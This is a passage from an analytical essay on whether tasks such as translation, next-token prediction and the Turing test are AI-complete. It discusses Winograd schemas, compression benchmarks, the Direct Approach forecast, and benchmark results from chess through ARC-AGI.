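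A more flexible version uses pronouns. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Computer scientists call such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1970 doctoral thesis. In French a trophy is masculine (*le trophée*) and a suitcase is feminine (*la valise*), so a correct translation has *il est trop grand* in the first case and *elle est trop petite* in the second. The French pronoun therefore shows what the translator took "it" to mean. Davis (2016) recounts in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* that Winograd had justified his original example by its French translation. In that example, city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit because "they" fear violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocate it. Winograd later changed the women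 to demonstrators, which removed the clue in French.

Davis's general method for constructing such sentences is to find a distinction that the target language requires but the source language leaves open, then write a sentence in which only background knowledge can settle it. The method works between many languages. In German, for example, *ihre Mutter* can mean "her mother" or "their mother". If Marie finds five abandoned kittens in the cellar, an English translator should write "their mother" if the text says that *ihre Mutter* had died, and "her mother" if it says that *ihre Mutter* was displeased.

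One can ask a perfect translator any yes-or-no question by writing a story in which the correct pronoun depends on the answer. To find out whether 91 is prime, for example, one could ask for a French translation of this story: "The girls said that 91 is prime. The boys said that it isn't. The teacher, who never makes mistakes, told the class that they were right." French has two words for "they", *elles* for a group of girls and *ils* for boys or a mixed group. Only one side can be right, and 91 is 7 times 13, so the translation should use *ils*. If the number were 97, which is prime, it should use *elles*.

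French speakers also write *ils* when they don't know who is meant, so a careful user would swap the girls and the boys, ask again, and check that the pronoun changes as it should. This check would have been needed in 2016, when Davis could not get a feminine plural "they" out of the online translators he tried, even for an English sentence about girls who sang and danced.

The converter is very weak, as Aaronson's rule requires. It puts the question into a fixed story and cannot do arithmetic, so the translator has to supply the answer. Longer answers can be found by asking more yes-or-no questions, just as yes-or-no answers were enough to find a whole Hamiltonian cycle. For example, one can find the name of a city by asking whether its first letter is in the first half of the alphabet, then halving the remaining letters until one is left, which takes at most five questions per letter. If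 a translator always chose the pronoun that fits the facts, question answering would reduce to translation.

### Why a good translator may not know the answer

Human translators don't meet this standard, and nobody expects them to. Suppose a story written in 1980 had used Fermat's last theorem instead of the claim about 91. Mathematicians didn't prove the theorem until the 1990s, so no translator could have worked out which children were right. A professional would have written *ils* or reworded the sentence to avoid the pronoun, and no editor would have called it a bad translation. A competent reader of the English wouldn't have known who was right either, and a translation only has to convey what such a reader could get from the original.

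If the translator is as good as a person but no better, the method recovers only what people work out as they read. That includes a lot of common sense and some easy arithmetic but not proofs of hard theorems, so a machine could match the best human translators without being able to prove anything new.

Even when the translator knows the answer, the translation may not reveal it. Davis found that Google Translate sometimes left out the pronoun in Spanish and Italian, which is grammatical in both languages, though he thought this would rarely work for both sentences of a schema. Human translators can hide the answer on purpose. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) describes a sentence in which a girl eats fewer beans than meat because one of the two made her full. A literal Estonian translation has a singular verb, which fits the meat but not the beans, so the verb reveals the answer. The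 human translators removed this clue by writing that she became full *from* the food. A user could ask a person not to do this, but a machine that only translates would translate the request instead of following it.

A more basic problem is that real translation programs can be good on average and still lack the ability that the reduction relies on. In *Wino-X*, Emelin and Sennrich (2021) collected thousands of English sentences with an ambiguous "it" and paired each with two translations that differed in the gender of the pronoun. They checked which translation a program rated as more probable. Nine programs, translating into German, French or Russian, chose correctly between 49.6% and 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. Bilingual people got 84% to 88%. The programs mostly chose whichever pronoun was more common in their training text, and extra training on such sentences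 raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points at best. Some of these were strong systems for their time by the usual measure, which compares a program's output with a human translation. Sentences like Bar-Hillel's are rare (he guessed that a whole scientific article might not contain one), so a program can get them all wrong and still score almost as well on that measure.

This matters for a forecast based on progress in translation, because programs can translate better every year without getting any closer to the oracle that the argument requires. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that language models did learn to resolve such pronouns in English, but they don't seem to have learned this from translation.

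The evidence for this comes from *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study first published in 2020. The researchers wrote 1,200 Chinese test items, each with a right and a wrong English translation. In one pair, the same Chinese construction means "repair the legs of the table" or "the hammer that repairs the table", depending only on the last noun. The best translation program chose correctly 60.1% of the time. The researchers also tested general language models on the English translations alone, using the 1,124 items for which the English is enough to tell which translation is right. The best of these models chose correctly 71.2% of the time. It had learned more common sense from ordinary text than the translation programs had learned from examples of translation. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, later confirmed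 that adding knowledge from general pretraining to translation programs helps them with common sense.

### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, doubts that a task like translation could be AI-complete, even if machines did it perfectly. In his working notes *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, he imagines a program that produces first-rate translations of difficult mathematics books, and supposes that it understands the mathematics deeply. Its users still couldn't ask it questions or have it prove a theorem, because it only takes text in one language and returns it in another. He writes that "interface matters" and concludes that no narrowly defined problem is AI-complete.

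Nielsen makes a similar point about vision. A perfect classifier, which names what is in a photograph, doesn't obviously let anyone trace the outlines of the objects in it. Covering parts of a photograph to see when the classifier stops answering "dog" wouldn't locate the dog's tail, because a perfect classifier would recognise the dog from its head alone. A program that traces outlines well in single photographs may still fail on video, where he has seen objects jump in and out from one frame to the next.

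The story about the girls and boys shows that a translator's interface is less restrictive than Nielsen suggests, since anyone can use it to ask yes-or-no questions. But the story doesn't help much with his mathematical example. At most, a program has to follow a proof to translate it, and having to choose a pronoun won't make the program search for a proof that the text doesn't contain.

Models that follow instructions are a better answer to him. These are language models that developers have trained further on requests and suitable responses, so that a user can ask for almost anything in ordinary words. Ismayilzada and colleagues compared a small language model, LLaMA, with Alpaca, a version of it trained this way. LLaMA averaged 46.8 on their tasks, worse than guessing (49.3), and Alpaca averaged 55.2. The extra training may have made knowledge already in the network usable, or it may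 only have taught the network how to answer yes or no.

With such models, the same system can translate a passage and discuss it. Google Translate now uses Google's general-purpose model Gemini, which helps it translate idioms such as "stealing my thunder" correctly. In February 2026 the company added explanations of when and why to use one phrasing or another. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, credits these to Gemini's multilingual abilities. Unlike Nielsen's imagined translator, which couldn't take a question, the program has even answered questions that it should have translated, as Android Authority reported, and Google had trouble stopping it from doing so.

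So adding the interface can take little work, at least for a system that has learned from text of every kind. But this doesn't show that translation is AI-complete, because Google started with a general system and used it to translate, rather than converting a translator into a general system. Gemini has many abilities that translation doesn't need, so its success at other tasks wouldn't count as a reduction under Ho and colleagues' definition. Following instructions isn't a narrow task either, since an instruction can ask for anything that someone can put into words.

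Nielsen's claim about narrow tasks therefore still stands, though he accepts that the other problems might become much easier if engineers can retrain the network rather than just query it. He says that someone would have to show this case by case. For translation, the clean test would be to train a system only on translated texts until it matched professional translators, then measure how much more training it needed to answer questions or prove theorems. If it needed very little, translation would be close to AI-complete in the sense that matters for a forecast. Developers have little commercial reason to try this, since they can already get a good translator by training a model on general text.

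## Does predicting text contain every other intellectual task?

Developers train general language models mostly by having them predict text. The model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. If a good enough predictor could do every task that people do in writing, prediction would be AI-complete for text, and forecasters could track progress on this one task instead of many separate ones.

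### From a predictor to an answerer

Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, gives a short argument that it could. Imagine an oracle that gives the exact probability *P*(*s*) of any string *s* in human writing. Let *q* be a conversation that ends in a question, *a* a possible answer, and *qa* the two joined together. Then the probability of the answer given the question is

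*P*(*a* | *q*) = *P*(*qa*) / *P*(*q*).

Suppose one conversation in a million starts with "What colour is the sky?" and eight in ten million start with that question followed by "Blue." The probability of "Blue" is then 80%. A machine that chose its answers with these probabilities would answer exactly as people do, so a judge in a Turing test could not tell it from a person. Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant would give the same answers. If they differ, the machine can pass more easily, because the judge will attribute some odd answers to normal variation.

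Nobody has to list all the possible answers. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

*P*(*s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>…*s*<sub>n</sub>) = *P*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*s*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*s*<sub>n</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>…*s*<sub>n−1</sub>).

A user can get an answer from a next-token predictor by giving it the question, picking a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adding that token to the text and repeating. The converter needs only a source of random numbers, so it is about as weak as Aaronson's rule could require.

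For other tasks, the converter has to do more. Mahoney gives an example from speech recognition, a recording that could be heard as "recognize speech" or "reckon eyes peach". A predictor can assign the first phrase a higher probability as English, but someone still has to build a model of how each phrase sounds. Mahoney limits his claim to systems that read and write text, and leaves out vision and robotics.

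A perfect predictor would give the answer a person would probably write, so, like Yampolskiy's HumanAverage, it would usually fail at a difficult proof. A user might try to get a better answer by starting the text with the title page of a respected journal, but the predictor would have to allow for the possibility that the page came from a hoax or a novel.

### Is a predictor limited to human ability?

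The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks prediction is harder than this suggests. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting text can take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves.

A text might list a number followed by its prime factors, as in "91, 7, 13". The writer could start with 7 and 13 and multiply them, but the predictor sees 91 first and has to factor it. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product. Similarly, scientists can copy measurements from their instruments into a paper's results section, but the predictor has to anticipate them from the description of the experiment.

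Perfect prediction is therefore AI-hard, since it includes tasks that no human can do. Yudkowsky concludes that language models are trained on a harder task than being a human. One could reply that ordinary life also sets people problems they can't solve, and that nobody becomes superhuman just by facing them. Such a task leaves room for a network to surpass people, but what the network learns also depends on how much each improvement helps its score and how easily training can find it. Never learning to factor large numbers barely hurts a network's score, because text that requires factoring makes up a tiny part of what people write.

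### Prediction as compression

This score is the log loss. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p* nats, or −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten bits.

Log loss also measures how far a predictor can compress text. The shortest code for a string of probability *P* has about −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits, and arithmetic coding comes within one bit of this. It assigns each string an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the string's probability, then stores the shortest binary number in that interval. A second copy of the predictor can recover the text by working out the same intervals. People predict text well but can't compress it this way because, as Mahoney explains, no two people would assign exactly the same probabilities.

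Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that optimal compression is harder than the Turing test. A machine can pass the test by always giving the most likely reply, but a compressor must also get the probabilities of unlikely replies right. He proposed compression as an inexpensive, objective test of intelligence. Experiments in which people guessed the next letter had put the information in English at no more than 1.3 bits per character, but the best of the seven programs he tested needed 1.86 for *Alice in Wonderland*.

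Since 2006, the Hutter Prize has paid people to compress an extract from Wikipedia without losing anything. In 2007 a winning program reached 1.319 bits per character, and Baldrson announced in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that compression had almost reached human performance. The prize's records, in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, list the next winner at 1.278 in 2009 and another at 1.225 in 2017. These were specialised compression programs that couldn't hold a conversation.

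The threshold was poor because the human figure came from ordinary prose in capital letters and spaces, while Wikipedia files also contain formatting codes, many of which compress easily. Mahoney noted that nobody had measured how well people predict the Wikipedia file. The prize therefore didn't refute his argument about perfect prediction, but it did show that one can infer little about ability from an average loss that happens to match a human one.

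The Hutter Prize has also become a poor way to track AI progress. Entrants must include their program's size in the compressed total, which stops them from hiding the text in the program. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* points out that this rule also excludes the large models that now predict text best. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size, and the prize's text is one gigabyte.

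### What average loss can hide

When Rudiak-Gould and Bowery (2006) debated the prize in an online discussion group, Rudiak-Gould objected that intelligence may hardly affect the size of a file. A compressed record of physics experiments, he wrote, might hold a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of random noise, so discovering the theory would barely shrink the file.

The same can happen in ordinary text, where a model can go from almost always missing the decisive tokens to nearly always getting them right while its average loss hardly changes. Suppose one token in 1,000 is decisive, such as the word that states whether a drug worked or the key step in a proof. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1%, its loss on that token is 4.61 nats. Raising the probability to 90% cuts the loss to 0.11 nats. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that 4.5-nat improvement is only 0.0045 nats per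 token.

The example assumes that the new ability helps with nothing else. A model that understands a proof should also predict some of the surrounding words better, which would make the improvement easier to see. But a forecaster who has only the average can't tell whether a small fall came from learning the decisive tokens or from predicting commas slightly better.

### The direct approach

A well-known forecast by Barnett and Besiroglu, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), tries to infer a model's ability from its average loss. They developed this method, which they call the direct approach, at the research institute Epoch AI. They ask how much text an expert would have to read to tell a model's output from a human's. If a model could write whole scientific papers that experts couldn't tell from real ones, they reason, it would be at least as competent as the scientists.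 A forecaster can then use one threshold instead of a list of tasks.

Their starting point is a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022, when they trained a model called Chinchilla. It gives the loss of a model with *N* adjustable parameters trained on *D* tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

*E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. Barnett and Besiroglu treat it as the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms then together equal the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The KL divergence is also the average evidence, in nats per token, that the text gives an ideal judge about whether a human or the model wrote it.

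Suppose the judge starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence either way, when the odds are 9 to 1. Reaching those odds takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. One judgement in ten will be wrong, so the average evidence in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. Dividing this by the KL divergence per token gives the average number of tokens an ideal judge needs. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token, that is about 176 tokens.

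Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor". Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which uses the method to forecast dates, gives this factor a median of 53, taken from a poll of staff. The length of text that a language model must sustain is also a guess, based on the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens.

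The table applies these numbers to a 5,600-token paper, using the model's central values for the scaling law. The slowdown factors are the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of Epoch AI's distribution.

| Slowdown factor | Largest divergence allowed (nats per token) | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.84 | 0.003 | about 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> |
| 53.1 | 0.017 | about 9 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
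| 290 | 0.091 | about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

When Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, the largest training run had used about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The requirement ranges from about ten times that to tens of billions of times that, depending on how observant the judge is. The range is wide because loss falls very slowly with scale. Under this scaling law, making the convincing text ten times as long takes about three million times as much computation.

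They regard the result as an upper bound, since a machine can be competent without resembling a person, as Go programs are. But the rare-token example shows how it could be too low. If human authors always get the decisive token right and the model gives it a probability of 1%, these errors add 0.0046 nats per token to the divergence. The middle row allows more than three times that, so a model could miss nearly every decisive token and still pass. A real expert would look for those tokens and could expose the model within a page or two. A single slowdown factor can't represent this, because it makes the judge equally likely to miss any kind of evidence.

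The scaling law doesn't separate the two kinds of progress either. For a model of Chinchilla's size, about 14% more training computation would lower the loss by the same 0.0045 nats as learning the decisive tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The experiment would also test whether the factor stays the same for different kinds of text. A reader of Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* pointed out that the law describes average loss on internet text, which could keep falling as a model learns more about web pages, even if its understanding of science doesn't improve.

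### What became of the forecast

Epoch AI's model combines the computation requirement with projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms. When it came out in May 2023, its median date for transformative AI was 2036. Epoch AI later revised several inputs and adjusted for the requirement being an upper bound. The median was then 2029, and the probability of transformative AI was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

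Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, put other people's estimates into the original version. They came from a 2022 tournament whose participants had predicted spending on AI and the efficiency of algorithms. With the estimates of the superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, the median moved to 2065. With the experts' estimates it was 2052. The superforecasters' own probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, but the model gave 53% when it used their inputs. They evidently didn't believe that enough computation would be sufficient. (They were asked about a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, which is a demanding definition.)

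In *Now this is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the two guessed parameters, the slowdown factor and the length of text, and found that the median could move decades later. It also reported that Epoch AI's researchers had tried to replicate DeepMind's scaling law in 2024 and found inconsistencies in the published data.

The method's inventors never put much weight on the dates. When Barnett introduced it, he wrote that it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting dates, though he thought existing models were probably worse. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (April 2025) described Besiroglu as having "2045+ timelines". The method's lasting contribution is probably the link between loss and the length of text a judge needs, which is mathematically sound for an ideal judge. The step from that link to the ability to do science remains an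 assumption.

### Text that leaves out the steps

Whether training on text can produce a good enough predictor is a separate problem. Guerzhoy had suggested that human behaviour might be much easier to learn from examples that include people's written working. Malach (2023) proves a result of this kind in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. For any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a very simple next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate it.

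The predictor can be linear, meaning it chooses each token by adding up weighted contributions from the earlier ones. One such step can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs *a* and *b* is 1. But the predictor can compute it in two steps if it first outputs an intermediate token *c* that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The first step sets *c* to 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 2, and the second outputs 1 if *a* + *b* − 2*c* is at least 1. Any efficient computation breaks down into a reasonable number of such steps, and each is easy to learn if the training text shows its result.

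Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a function needs its length complexity. Leaving out intermediate steps can make a function much harder to learn. One of his examples is deciding whether a hidden subset of *n* bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Common training methods need a number of training steps that grows like 2<sup>n</sup> to learn this from inputs and answers alone. The task becomes efficiently learnable with intermediate tokens, and the number needed grows only like the logarithm of *n*. Malach also trained a simple network, without the attention layers that language models use, to multiply four-digit numbers from fully worked examples. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, which had no such training.

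The theorem doesn't show that prediction is AI-complete. Each function needs its own training texts, and in the proof they come from a machine that already computes the function. Producing the texts for scientific research this way would require a program that already does scientific research. By Aaronson's rule, this doesn't count as a reduction, because the converter does the task itself. Malach accepts that texts with enough intermediate steps might be expensive or impossible to get.

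Published text often leaves out the reasoning behind it, which limits models that learn from it. A mathematics paper contains the finished proof but rarely the failed attempts before it, and an experienced engineer may not be able to explain how she found a fault. A perfect predictor would have to work out the missing steps itself, but a network gets no direct training on them.

In 2025 and 2026, leading developers trained models on text and then made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This can supply steps missing from the text, because the model writes its own and the program only has to check the result. It can also get the model to give the correct answer instead of the one a typical writer would give, without teaching it anything new.

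Reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model new steps, which would mean that prediction had left out part of the ability, or it may mainly draw out an ability the model already had by changing which answer it gives. Experiments on transfer are better evidence on this question than developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning, which is consistent with both explanations. Either way, prediction alone was not the most efficient route to the systems developers wanted. Forecasters should also ask which tasks the extra training can improve, since a program can check a sum or run a piece of code in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a line of research was a good idea.

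## What happened when tasks called AI-complete were solved?

Machines now do several tasks that people once said would require general intelligence, so one can check what else each successful system could do. By Ho and colleagues' definition, if even one champion chess program can't be adapted to other tasks with little extra work, those tasks don't reduce to chess. A program that plays chess and also writes essays is much weaker evidence that essay writing does reduce to chess, because it may have learned the two skills separately.

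### One system for each task

Until about 2019, nearly every success came from a system that could do only one thing. Chess is the clearest case. The AI pioneers Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might turn down a game with the words "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. It could only play chess, and it examined up to 200 million positions a second using chips that IBM had designed for the game.

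Shapiro and the Jargon File both listed vision as AI-complete. Researchers measured progress on one part of it, object recognition, with an annual contest that used the ImageNet photographs. A program had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories and could make five guesses. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto got 15.3% wrong, while the next best entry got 26.2% wrong. By 2015, a system from Microsoft got only 3.6% wrong, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised on the categories. More than a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog, which gives the machine an advantage. These networks could name what was in a photograph but couldn't answer a question about it. Engineers found that they could retrain the networks for other visual tasks, such as outlining objects, with much less data than they would need to train new ones. So a solution to one visual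 task could be converted to another fairly easily, but not to the other tasks on Shapiro's list.

Von Ahn and colleagues claimed that reading a CAPTCHA was a hard AI problem, not that it required general intelligence. They expected to gain either way, since an unbroken test would keep programs out and breaking one would advance AI. In 2003, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that read 92% of the images in a one-word test used by Yahoo. By 2014, researchers at Google had a network that solved 99.8% of the hardest distorted-word puzzles in the company's own system. They had designed it to read house numbers in street photographs, so this was a real conversion between tasks, though both tasks consist of copying characters from a picture. Breaking the tests did advance AI, but the advance was mostly limited to better ways of reading distorted characters.

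Translation followed a similar course, despite Bar-Hillel's argument that it needs unlimited knowledge of the world. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their program translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, according to bilingual raters who scored one sentence at a time. The program could only translate. Emelin and Sennrich tested specialised translation programs in 2021 and found that they still chose pronouns no better than chance when the choice depended on common sense.

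In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, as a replacement for the Turing test that would be easy to mark and hard to cheat. The best of six programs in a 2016 contest on similar pronoun problems got 58% right, when guessing would give about half. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences, 57.1%, to 2018. In 2019, a language model with extra training on similar sentences reached 90.1%. People score between 92% and 96% in most studies of such sentences.

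*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, whose authors include two people who helped develop the test, concludes that success on it didn't bring general common sense. Models that picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation from a list. When other researchers marked the answers more strictly and removed accidental clues, scores fell sharply. In February 2011, Hofstadter had warned one of the test's developers by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another AI researcher, said that a smart graduate student could probably do it. The first system to do much better than chance came from a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, who later became the first author of the paper on the test's defeat.

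The developers attribute their mistake partly to assuming that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people do. Hofstadter seems to have similarly assumed in 1979 that a machine would have to play chess the way people do.

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that each task, at the standard people tested, needs general intelligence. They are weaker evidence about the tasks that remain unsolved, which are more likely to need something broader because narrow systems have already solved many of the tasks they can. But experts were poor at predicting which tasks narrow systems could solve, so forecasters should discount present-day claims that a task needs general intelligence.

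A solver for one task didn't become a solver for the others, but the method behind it often worked on them too. Neural networks trained on large sets of examples worked for photographs in 2012, then for CAPTCHAs and translation. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning program to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each. Each network could play only its own game, but after the first, adding a game took little more than its rules and another training run. This matters for forecasts because a method that works on many tasks can bring the dates when they are solved closer together, even if no task reduces to another.

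### One model for many tasks

The language model that reached 90.1% on Winograd schemas was trained first on general text and then on pronouns. Later models were also trained on general text but needed no separate training for each task. By 2024, a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the top systems for most language pairs in the annual comparison of translation programs. The same general models were then given the Turing test, which Yampolskiy had used as his first example of an AI-complete problem.

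Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test in the form usually attributed to Turing. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. A machine's win rate is how often the interrogator picked it as the human, so 50% means interrogators did no better than guessing.

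Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The longer set also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison.

| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
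|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and the newer GPT-5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

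Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that his criterion for passing was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man pretends to be a woman. People often mistake the 70% figure for the pass mark. Interrogators correctly identified the human 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona, so it would have passed at the 70% mark even though they were usually right.

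GPT-4.5's breadth doesn't explain its score, although believers in AI-completeness would expect a system that can also write software, translate and explain physics to pass. The model had the same knowledge and skills with both sets of instructions, but it won twice as often with the persona. GPT-4o could do far more than ELIZA but did no better in the test. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. One of their most accurate reasons for judging a witness to be human was that the witness didn't know something, so a machine that showed everything it could do would have lost.

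Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't win by tricks alone, because every game compares it with a real person and it has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. This is a good reason to accept that the models imitate people well in short conversations. But Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Bergen adds in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out on their own how to do so.

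A newer model may have closed this gap. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions from a description of the experiment, then tested it in Finnish. They expected it to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out that Finns have some ability to tell the difference. In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only two.

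The ability to pass for a person didn't come with the ability to plan. GPT-4.1 came out about two weeks after Jones and Bergen first released their results in spring 2025, and it was nearly useless at the planning problems that computer scientists use to test specialist programs. In these problems, a planner receives a formal description of a situation, a goal and the possible actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, including stacking blocks, making sandwiches and directing planetary rovers. The largest had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. A separate program checked every plan, and the language models couldn't use tools.

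GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. In the updated version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best specialist, Scorpion Maidu, which had won a section of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234. Their relative performance varied widely by kind of problem. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but Gemini solved only 16 of the rover problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

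Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a specialist planner. The number of problems solved fell to 152 for GPT-5 and 231 for Gemini. Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. But on the four kinds it never identified, it lost only seven of the 141 problems it had solved before. This suggests that it can plan from an abstract description. The language models need large clusters of chips, however, while the specialist planners had one processor core and 30 minutes for each problem. The specialist planners are also still clearly better when the task is to find the shortest plan rather than any plan that works.

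There are at least two explanations for why one model can now translate, pass for a person and plan. The tasks may share ingredients, such as keeping track of a situation over many steps, so that a model that acquires these improves at all the tasks. Or the skills may have improved together because developers trained larger networks on more data of every kind, which could improve both translation and planning even if the two were unrelated. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's jump probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. That seems to fit the first explanation, but outsiders can't check whether the training included planning problems. One model's range of abilities is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as correlations between scores or experiments on training.

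### A test designed to resist narrow solutions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at a fixed task is little evidence of intelligence. Drawing on Deep Blue and its successors, he reasoned that developers can get high skill at almost any fixed task by supplying enough training data or enough of their own knowledge. He proposed measuring how well a system learns new tasks from very little experience, and released a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the solver needs only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry.

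Chollet also expected that people could program a human-level ARC-AGI solver to do a wide range of other tasks just by giving it a few demonstrations. This claim that success would transfer easily makes ARC-AGI more informative than most tests in this history.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, now runs the series and has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 also uses grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by acting. People can solve all of them.

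| Version | Released | Best early AI score | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20%, in a 2020 contest | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 4% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The winner of the 2020 contest searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, the sort of narrow solution Chollet had hoped to rule out, but it solved only about a fifth of the puzzles. General models did much better. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use far more computation. Three months later, the foundation estimated that the same system would get about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. If a solver for one set of grid puzzles fails almost completely on the next, one shouldn't expect it to convert easily into one for science or engineering.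 Later models did well on both sets, but they had much more training, so they don't show that the first solver could have been converted.

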